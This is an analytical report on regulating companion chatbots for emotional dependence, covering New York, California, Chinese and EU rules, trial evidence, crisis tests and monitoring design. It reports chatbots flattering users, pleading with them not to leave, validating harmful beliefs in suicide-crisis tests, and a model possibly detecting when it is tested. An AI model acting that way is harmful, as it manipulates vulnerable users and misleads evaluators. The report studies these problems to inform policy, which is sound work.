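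Detecting a problem doesn't guarantee a better reply. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), models asked to assess a user's distress did about equally well whether or not the user was delusional, but in conversation they intervened less when the distress was part of a delusion. Test results also may not apply to the products people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that researchers almost always test models through a developer's interface rather than the app.

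Automatic screening is even less reliable here than for emotional dependence because the cases are rarer. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, if a detector caught 80% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about one in 19 flagged users would have those signs. Mehta and colleagues advise against using their own labels for diagnosis, screening or automatic enforcement.

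## Checking existing rules against the evidence

New York, California and China have adopted rules specifically for companion chatbots, and the European Union's AI Act covers them along with many other AI systems. All four require companies, at least in some circumstances, to tell users they are talking to a machine. But most of the evidence on emotional dependence comes from people who knew that from the start.

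### What the laws require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers a fairly narrow kind of product. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system apparently has to do all three to qualify. The definition excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

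The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell every user at the beginning of any interaction that they are not communicating with a human. Operators needn't repeat this opening notice more than once a day, but they must notify users at least every three hours if an interaction continues. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

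California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its definition of a chatbot is slightly broader than New York's, because a chatbot can qualify without remembering users or asking them unprompted questions (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025). Adults must get a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours of a continuing interaction (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). The reminder must also state that the chatbot is not human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the law.

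SB 243 also requires operators to publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. One that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed would have given all users the three-hour notice and required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. A version before the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would still have limited engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally. Legislators removed these provisions, along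 with a requirement for outside audits, before the bill became law. Of the removed provisions, the limits on design most directly addressed what happens to a user over weeks.

China's Interim Measures have applied since 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style and provide sustained emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The definition in the December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), did not include the word "sustained" and covered emotional interaction of any duration.

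The main provisions on extended use are these:

- Article 8 bans excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships.
- Article 10 bars providers from making dependence, or the replacement of social contact, a goal of the service.
- Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors.
- Article 18 requires providers to remind users to watch their usage time after every two hours of continuous use. If a provider finds signs of excessive dependence, it must also warn the user prominently that the content comes from an AI.
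- Article 19 requires providers to let users leave easily, without prolonging the conversation to stop them.

English summaries of Article 18 can mislead. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) calls the two-hour notice a break reminder, but Article 18 doesn't require providers to suggest a break. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the notice as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation the notice applies to all users.

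The EU AI Act has no rules tied to the length of a conversation. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their decision-making and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's preamble adds that such harm may accumulate over time, which makes the ban potentially relevant to months of conversation. But growing fond of a chatbot is neither impaired decision-making nor significant harm. Some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk, a category with stricter duties, according to 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun.

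Among other American states, Maine requires a clear notice without specifying how often it must appear, while Utah requires one before a user gets access and again if the user asks. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and will restrict some manipulative tactics toward minors, including reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it.

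| Rule | Problem it targets | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| First notice in New York and the EU | Mistaking a chatbot for a person | Once a day in New York; by the first interaction in the EU |
| New York's repeated notice | Losing sight of this in a long conversation | Every three hours |
| California's reminder for known minors | The same, and long use without a break | Every three hours |
| China's time reminder | Long continuous use | Every two hours |
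| Crisis protocols in New York and California | Suicide and self-harm | When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| California's annual reports | Suicide and self-harm | Once a year from July 2027 |
| China's warning about dependence | Emotional dependence or addiction | When the provider finds signs of it |
| China's ban on inducing dependence | Dependence and damaged relationships | At any time |
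| The EU's ban on manipulation | Distorted decisions that lead to significant harm | At any time |

None of these rules is aimed at over-reliance on wrong advice or at loss of skill. The New York and Chinese rules also exclude most assistants for work and study, where those problems are most likely to arise.

### Why a two- or three-hour timer misses the measured effects

People in the DeepMind trial felt closer to a chatbot after five conversations of 15 to 20 minutes. In the steering-vector trial, people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month, and their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over that time. A reminder after two or three hours of conversation would not have appeared in either trial. The five DeepMind conversations would have taken at most 100 minutes even back to back. The steering-vector conversations totaled at most 3 hours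 and 20 minutes, spread over the whole month, if people kept to the requested times.

If New York's law had applied to the two trials, its daily notice would have appeared in both, but it would have told participants nothing new. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate seven statements about attachment every week, and all seven called the chatbot "the AI" or "this AI". These were reminders of a kind, yet participants' sadness at stopping still rose. The trial had no group without the questionnaires, so it can't show whether sadness would have risen faster without them.

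Session length may also be a poor sign of dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, young adults' answers suggested that how often they turned to a chatbot and how their use had changed were more useful indicators than session length. Someone who opens an app 30 times a day for four minutes each time uses it for two hours in total but would never set off a session timer.

Long sessions may still be harmful. The trials did not test five-hour conversations, and OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. But that problem depends on how much text has built up, which session length measures only roughly. A fast typist can fill a context in an hour, while someone who returns to the same conversation for 20 minutes every evening can build up a very long context in two weeks without ever having a long session.

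### When one interaction ends and the next begins

New York's law does not define "interaction", so it is unclear whether a user who stops for dinner and comes back has started a new one. China's measures do not define "continuous use" either. The table shows how many notices a day the rules would require for three hypothetical patterns of use. It leaves out the general duty in California and China to disclose that a chatbot is an AI.

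| Use in one day | New York | California, known minor | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 minutes, a 20-minute supper, then 100 minutes | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Seven hours without a pause | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The middle row depends on whether the operator treats supper as the end of the interaction. If it does, someone can talk to a companion for 3 hours and 20 minutes every evening and never see a repeated notice. New York also requires the opening notice only once a day, so the second conversation of the day doesn't need one. An operator could even treat a minute of silence as the end of an interaction, though a court might well reject that reading.

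Counting generously instead produces unnecessary notices. If an app left open in the background counts as a continuing interaction, a user who has typed only two messages since lunch will get a notice. She may then learn to dismiss notices without reading them.

### Do reminders that a chatbot isn't human help?

Senator Kristen Gonzalez, a sponsor of New York's legislation, argued in the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* that vulnerable users need protection from relying on digital companionship instead of direct support from people they can trust. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, legislators more generally see notices as a way to prevent deception and curb excessive engagement.

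Preventing deception is the easier aim to defend. Someone who believes that a person is typing needs to know otherwise, and one sentence can tell them. Curbing engagement depends on the further assumption that users who know they are talking to a machine are much less likely to become emotionally dependent. 段 and colleagues state this assumption in their commentary on China's rules but cite no evidence for it.

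Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disputed that assumption in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They did not test reminders themselves but drew on other research about people's relationships with chatbots. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case:

1. People in relationships with chatbots generally know that their companion isn't human, and this doesn't stop them from becoming strongly attached.
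2. Many people confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is supposed to weaken.
3. Some users get real support from a chatbot and are sad that it is artificial. Reminding an isolated person of this could make them feel more alone.
4. In extreme cases, a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality.

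The first point has good support. The trial participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and an experiment on AI labels found that almost everyone knew this without a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people discussed policy with a chatbot. Some first saw a label stating that it was an AI, some saw a disclosure that it was meant to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Afterwards, 98% of the control group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, compared with 99% of each of the other groups. Almost 30% of the control group wrongly remembered seeing an AI label.

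The disclosure of persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. Unlike the AI label, it gave people information they might not have had, though only 79% recalled it, compared with 98% for the label. The experiment tested a single notice before a conversation about policy, so it provides only indirect evidence about notices that interrupt conversations with a companion chatbot every three hours.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's second point is more speculative and fits awkwardly with the first. If users already know that a chatbot isn't human, a notice could make them confide more only by bringing that fact to mind just as they decide what to share. A reminder might also help in the same way, so the direction of the effect is an open question that an experiment could answer.

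The evidence for the fourth point is very thin. It includes a final message in which one young person who died by suicide expressed a wish to join the chatbot. The message shows that such a wish can exist, but not that a reminder would have strengthened it. The risk is still serious enough to justify testing different wordings before giving the same notice to every user, including those in crisis. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose all reminders. They expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations and call for research on when to send them.

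Part of their criticism concerns a harsher notice than the one New York adopted. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says New York's notice also tells users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", and Morrison Foerster's summary includes similar wording. The enacted section, however, requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human.

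The milder wording is probably less upsetting, but it doesn't address what some users get wrong. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people in the steering-vector trial were more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. Many users in the study of delusional conversations treated their chatbot as sentient. Someone can hold either belief and still agree that the chatbot isn't human. A notice that the chatbot has no feelings would contradict these beliefs directly, but it might hurt an isolated user more and would require the state to take a position on a disputed question.

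The argument against these reminders doesn't necessarily apply to reminders about time. Someone who has lost track of time may not know they have been chatting for two hours, and telling them doesn't belittle the companion. In Maier and colleagues' experiment with fractions, comparable feedback on how people had used an AI assistant led them to ask for fewer full answers. But that experiment covered one session of arithmetic, and a lonely person talking to a companion late at night may have less reason to stop.

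Zhao and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing a time limit, but it blocked AI completely. Loneliness fell slightly, but it fell no further among people who had used AI for more minutes a day, which gives little support for a limit aimed only at the heaviest users. A better test would randomly assign companion users to receive a reminder of the time they've spent, a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, or neither, and then measure their use, distress and contact with other people for several months.

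### Rules about the chatbot's behaviour

China's ban on inducing dependence is much closer to what the trials measured than any timer is. It applies to conversations of any length, and it concerns the product's behaviour rather than the user's knowledge. According to 段 and colleagues, the reasoning behind the ban is that a chatbot's endless patience may change what people expect of real relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues provide some experimental support, having found that three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives than three weeks with a neutral one.

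What a provider has to do to break the rule is less clear, because published versions of it differ. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an English article on a Chinese government site, lists catering excessively to users, inducing dependence and undermining relationships as alternatives, joined by "or". Latham & Watkins joins them with "and", while City-Yuwa's translation describes catering that induces dependence and thereby damages relationships. The relationship-seeking models in the steering-vector trial increased attachment without measurably worsening people's social health. A regulator might object to them under the first reading but would have a harder case under the other two.

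A regulator would also need to know how dependent users are. Just Security notes that the safety assessments providers must file have a category for usage time but no separate one for dependence. Providers must also look for signs of dependence in individual users, but automatic detection of rare emotional behaviour produces many false alarms. When a provider finds such signs, it must notify the user again that the content comes from an AI, which a dependent user almost certainly knows already.

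The duty to let users leave is easier to check, because a violation appears in the transcript. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Depending on their group, they got replies that the duty would cover, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" A regulator can forbid that reply without first proving that it causes dependence, and the rule applies whenever someone tries to leave, however short the session.

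The crisis protocols in New York and California also apply from the first minute, but only once a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A chatbot could respond well to the first such message and badly to one 200 turns later. Neither state's protocol rule specifies how far into a conversation the safeguards must keep working. To detect danger that builds gradually, operators would have to analyse more of what users write. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that even the current duties may lead companies to keep sensitive mental health information.

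Which products the rules cover matters as much as what the rules require. In the steering-vector trial, most people who had used AI for companionship had used a general-purpose assistant. GPT-4o, also a general-purpose assistant, wrote most of the identifiable replies in the study of delusional conversations. Whether New York's law covers such assistants depends partly on how their makers design and market them. Just Security raises the same problem with China's rule, since a writing assistant can become a confidant without being designed as one. New York's law also treats memory as one of the features that define a companion, although memory made little difference to attachment in the steering-vector trial.

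### Acting before the evidence is complete

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, argued for early action in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that the technology is unpredictable and that not every company has been diligent about guardrails, so being new isn't reason enough to let it thrive. Evidence is also slow to arrive. By the time a two-year trial that began today reported its results, the chatbot's maker would probably have replaced it several times. The alternative to early action in the United States is often to wait until someone is hurt and a family sues. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies how they evaluate the safety of their companion chatbots, and nearly a year later the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

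The number of people affected could be large even if the problem is rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment, which would be about 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users. However, attachment is not the same as harm, and the report describes the evidence on mental health as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies. The figure is therefore a better reason to pay attention to the problem than to adopt any particular rule.

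The case against early action is strongest where a rule takes something away from users. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have allowed companion chatbots for minors only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other dangerous behaviour. He warned that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban". Such a law may deprive some users of a real benefit. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study of young adults who used a companion chatbot, in which 3% said the chatbot had temporarily stopped them from thinking about suicide. Self-reports can't establish what would have happened without it.

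China has shown what a broad rule can do. In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the country's draft measures could place significant new burdens on companies. By mid-July, China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, had shut down the personas that users had created, with about ten days' notice. Some users had talked to their personas daily for two years, and others had modelled theirs on relatives who had died. The measures require advance notice when a service closes but set no minimum period.

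The companies chose this response themselves, partly because the rule left them to decide what counted as sustained emotional interaction. But in responding to a policy against dependence, they abruptly cut off people who may have been dependent. Smaller apps kept running, and Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns. Some users may therefore have moved their attachments to other apps instead of ending them.

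A rule should need more evidence when more harm would follow from its being wrong. Banning chatbots from begging users to stay would take almost nothing away from users, even if such begging never makes anyone dependent. A mistaken order to close companion chatbots would take away something many people value, and some would grieve. Repeated reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot cost companies little, but they could distress isolated users and leave legislators thinking they have dealt with dependence. These risks are a good reason to test the reminders soon, but not to abandon the opening notice, which still helps anyone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person.

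## Writing requirements that cover extended use

Anyone can check whether a company shows a notice every three hours, but compliance with a rule about dependence is much harder to check because dependence builds up over weeks and nobody can observe it directly. Before drafting such a rule, a regulator can ask five questions about the effect the rule is meant to address.

1. Does testing single replies miss it? A chatbot that often encourages a user to stay in may never give a reply that fails.
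2. Is there causal evidence about the feature that the rule would restrict?
3. How large is the harm, and for whom? The average effect can be close to zero even if a few people lose sleep, work or friends.
4. Can a provider or regulator measure it? A provider can count how often its chatbot begs users to stay, but it can't count its lonely users nearly as well.
5. Does a remedy work? Proof that a feature does harm isn't proof that a particular warning or limit reduces the harm.

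If the answer to one of the last four questions is "no", a rule may still make sense, but the answer affects which one. If a harm is severe but the causal evidence is weak, a duty to share data places little burden on users and may produce better evidence. If nobody can measure the effect reliably, the rule should address what the chatbot does instead of how the user feels. If nobody has tested the remedy, the regulator can require a trial first.

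### Tests before release

Only the provider has access to a model before its release, so the provider has to run the first tests. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard tests for its new models. Its concern is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a model passes if none of its output breaks the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment.

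On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader scored the updated GPT-5 at 97% and the August version at 50%. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. This gap is a good reason to have people check the grader's scores, but it doesn't prove they were too high, because the two comparisons used different older models.

OpenAI has since described several ways of testing whole conversations. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* describes a test in which the new model rewrote only the final reply in de-identified conversations that broadly represented recent use. This helps estimate how common bad replies would be, but it can't show how the conversations would have gone with the new model, because an older model wrote the earlier replies. The *GPT-5.1 System Card* describes testing whether a new model can recover in very long conversations that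 already contain bad replies from past models.

By May 2026, OpenAI was also testing its models with simulated users who react to what the model writes. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that 99.5% of GPT-5.3 Instant's replies in these conversations complied with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 96.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's. OpenAI reports that the drop was not statistically significant and that it saw no increase in bad replies in online experiments. It released the model and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

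The change looks larger when measured by failures, which rose from 0.5% to 3.7% of replies. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure with the older model and a 53% chance with the newer one. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real figures would be lower. Still, a rule should require reporting the share of conversations with any failure, as well as the share of replies that fail.

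A deterioration is also less likely to be statistically significant in a small test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 3.7%, a provider needs at least 300 independent replies from each model, and more if failures cluster. If the rule forbids only a "significant" deterioration, a provider can pass by testing less. A better rule would require the provider to show that any deterioration is smaller than a limit set in advance.

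Providers could also train a model on the test conversations, or narrow the policy that defines a failure. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing. A model may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. A regulator can reduce these problems by keeping some conversations secret and having an outside laboratory run the old and new models on them.

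All of these tests grade replies, so they can't show whether anyone becomes dependent. Before a major change, such as a new voice or memory feature, a provider could randomly assign volunteers to the old or new version for a month and count how many in each group repeatedly fail to cut down their use. If, for example, 10% did so with the old version and the regulator wanted to rule out a rise to 12%, the trial would need about 2,800 people in each group, more than the 2,028 in the whole month-long steering-vector trial. Only large providers could afford this, and even they could hardly run a year-long trial before every release, so regulators would have to look for slower effects after release.

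### A crisis test that outsiders can repeat

A regulator can sometimes test a company's products without the company's cooperation. Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, tested six products through their public interfaces for the crisis evaluation they published in October 2026. A language model played six invented people, including teenagers and an elderly widow, each at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. The researchers ran every combination ten times, for 20 turns each.

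They tested three Character.AI characters separately, which made eight set-ups in all, with 120 conversations each. A second language model then counted nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people.

| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
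| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The test used the same people and the same kinds of crisis for every product, so a regulator could repeat it after an update. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could be chance, but both differ from Replika by too much for chance to explain.

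Grok fully recognised the danger in 85% of conversations, yet most of its conversations contained repeated harmful behaviour. It would do well under a rule that covered only whether a chatbot detects suicidal users. A better rule would also cover how many harmful replies the chatbot gives and whether it directs the user to help.

The test has some weaknesses as a regulatory tool. Each conversation was a single session, so the test would need a version in which the same person returns over several days. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but this doesn't show that the judge model, GPT-5.4, applied them correctly. The company that makes GPT-5.4 also makes one of the products. Liao and colleagues have released their data and code, so others can repeat the test, but developers can also train for it. To limit this, a regulator could write new characters to the same specification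 for each round.

The results date from May to July 2026, and companion apps change without public version numbers, so nobody can be sure which version of an app a result describes. A law could require providers to publish version numbers.

### Monitoring after release

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also estimated that replies falling short of its standard on emotional reliance had become about 80% less common in recent real-world use.

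A law could require large providers to publish such figures regularly and have an outside auditor check the classifier against conversations that people have labelled. Compliance should depend on whether a provider investigates and explains any rise above an agreed level, not on whether its figures are low, because a provider can lower them by using a less sensitive classifier.

A classifier's mistakes matter more when the condition it detects is rare. In an invented example, 200 of an app's 100,000 users are emotionally dependent on it. The classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

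| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 998 | 1,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,802 | 98,822 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only about 15% of the flags are right, and whether that is good enough depends on what the app does with them. If it gives flagged users a slightly more careful reply or suggests ringing a friend, the 998 people flagged by mistake lose very little. If it locks flagged users out, it wrongly shuts out those 998 and abruptly cuts off 180 people who depend on it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated steps that respond to recurring and combined patterns of behaviour rather than to a single sign.

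A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. An independent check of the same quality would confirm 162 of the 180 flagged users who are dependent and only about 10 of the 998 who are not, so 94% of the remaining flags would be right. But both checks may wrongly flag someone who writes tragic love stories with the chatbot. If the second check repeated half of the wrong flags, only about a quarter of the remaining flags would be right.

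Running the classifier repeatedly also adds wrong flags. If the app ran it every week and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 40,600 people at least once in a year. If the errors always fell on the same people, the number would stay at 998. The real figure would probably be between the two.

The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of dependent users. In the example, it is nearly six times too high. A provider that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the estimate:

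true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

This gives (1.178% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.2%, the true share. But if the provider thought the false-flag rate was 1.1%, it would get about 0.09%, less than half the true share. Any duty to publish the share of affected users should therefore also cover the classifier's error rates and how the provider measured them.

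The app has to analyse the private conversations of all 100,000 people to find those 180. It also creates 998 records that wrongly suggest a psychological problem and could leak. Mitchell and colleagues warn that scores inferred from someone's text only weakly approximate particular traits unless they are properly validated. This is another reason not to attach the scores to a name.

A regulator can find out whether dependence is rising without learning users' names, because the provider can analyse a random sample, publish corrected totals and delete the individual labels. A warning about suicide may justify keeping a record about one person, but only with strict limits on its use, like those OpenAI sets for its safety summaries.

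### Limits on warmth, roles and memory

A regulator could also restrict a chatbot's design. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the human-like cues that designers add, such as names, voices and emotional language, from the human qualities that users see in a system. A rule can restrict the cues but can't control which human qualities users see.

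A limit on warmth would be hard to set. In the steering-vector trial, most measures of attachment peaked at a moderate setting, so a ban on only the warmest chatbots could still allow the ones that create the most attachment. Specific conduct is easier to check. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. The company also trains it not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, or to present itself as a substitute for their real relationships.

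Providers would have to build these limits into their products, and testers could look for violations in transcripts. A company might keep the model's replies within the limits but still send users affectionate notifications at midnight, so the limits should cover the whole product.

Agarwal and colleagues propose stricter duties for roles with a high risk of dependence, such as romantic companions. Their own data do not fit this proposal well. In the Reddit posts they analysed, signs of disruption to users' lives were most common with chatbots acting as a coach (25% of interactions), guardian (19%) or friend (17%). In Liao and colleagues' test, all three Character.AI characters did badly, although one was a therapist and another a bully. A company can also avoid the stricter duties by relabelling a girlfriend chatbot as a "wellness coach", and a general-purpose assistant has no fixed role.

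A character's role may still justify an extra requirement when it leads users to expect a specific service. For example, if an app calls a character a therapist, users can reasonably expect competent help in a crisis, so the character should have to pass a stricter crisis test.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* calls for a cap on memory between sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, on the grounds that memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. Neither the steering-vector trial nor the DeepMind trial gave clear evidence of this.

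A cap on memory could also make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a man says on Monday that he wants to hurt a colleague, and on Thursday asks what time her office closes. If the chatbot can't remember Monday's conversation, it has no reason to be cautious. A law could exempt notes kept only for safety, such as OpenAI's summaries. In tests on everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without these summaries, so the summaries probably do little to make a chatbot feel familiar.

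With such an exemption, the regulator would have to check that providers don't store ordinary personal details as safety notes. Users could also avoid the cap by continuing one conversation for months. The evidence that memory causes attachment is weak, so a general cap is hard to justify for now. A milder requirement would let users see and delete what a companion remembers.

### Data for outside researchers

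Donated chats are a poor substitute for access to a provider's records when studying months of use. Of the 303 people surveyed for Nguyen and colleagues' study, 167 agreed to share their conversations, but 37 sent only screenshots, which the researchers could not use. Only 63 people sent files with usable timestamps, and their median history covered 0.1 days, or between two and three hours.

A law could instead require providers to give researchers approved by a regulator a random sample of accounts, including those of people who have stopped using the product. The sample should include dates, model versions and memory settings. A provider would meet the requirement if an auditor could reproduce its published figures from the sample. Providers might try to weaken the requirement by citing privacy to remove so much detail that nobody could follow a user from month to month.

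Privacy is still a serious concern, because removing a woman's name does little to disguise her if she has described her divorce in detail. Researchers could analyse the conversations on secure computers and take away only totals. For similar reasons, Nguyen and colleagues analysed donated chats with language models on local computers and sent nothing to outside AI companies.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* also proposes that regulators require major platforms to publish independent audits of their effects on the population. The audits would examine whether heavy emotional use is associated with less human contact or more loneliness. They could detect changes too slow for a month-long trial to detect, but establishing a cause would be difficult because lonely people tend to use chatbots more.

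Providers could solve much of this problem with the kind of experiments they already run. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5.5 Instant in online experiments. If a provider randomly chose which users got a new version first, and asked both groups about their social lives, the audit would have a proper comparison. Users would have to agree to take part, and those who refused might differ from those who agreed.

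An audit takes nothing away from users, so a regulator can reasonably require one on weaker evidence than it would need for a memory cap. Duties based on a chatbot's role vary more in how much they take away. An extra crisis test for "therapist" chatbots takes little away from users, while a ban on romantic companions would remove something many of them value.

### Incident reports

A rule could require providers to report deaths, hospital admissions and serious violence when there is reason to think a chatbot contributed. To comply, a provider would have to report within a fixed time and preserve the relevant history, including the model version and any stored memories.

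Investigators often need more than the last few messages to see how a user's relationship with a chatbot developed. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to his family's Senate testimony, quoted in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, the chatbot gradually presented itself as his closest confidant and claimed to know him more deeply than his brother did.

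A provider that doesn't look for incidents may have few to report, so regulators should also accept reports from families and clinicians and check whether the provider knew of the same cases. Regulators also need to know how many people use each product, because ten reports from a small app may be more worrying than fifty from a large one. Even then, reports are more useful for finding failures that nobody had thought to test for than for showing how common a harm is.

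### Notice before a companion changes or closes

Users can lose a companion they value even if the company keeps the service open. One user in Nguyen and colleagues' study complained to a chatbot partner that it had stopped sending gifts, flowers and poems. A duty to give notice should therefore cover major changes to a companion's behaviour or memory, as well as closure.

The provider would have to announce the date, explain what will change and let users save their conversations. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend data portability and clear procedures for ending a service. A regulator can easily check whether the notice arrived on time and whether the export works. Deciding how long the notice should be is harder. The ten days that users of Doubao and Qwen received seem short, but accounts of distress after a closure can't show whether thirty days would have been easier.

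A company could avoid giving notice by calling a new personality a routine update. To prevent this, the regulator could require the company to run the old and new versions on the same conversations and give notice if most users can tell the versions apart. The rule should also forbid companies from using the notice to sell subscriptions, for instance by offering to save a companion for a monthly fee.

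A required notice period can do harm if it keeps a dangerous version running. If OpenAI had been required to wait a month before withdrawing its especially sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, the problem would have lasted longer. The law should let a provider withdraw an unsafe version immediately, as long as it tells users why on the same day.
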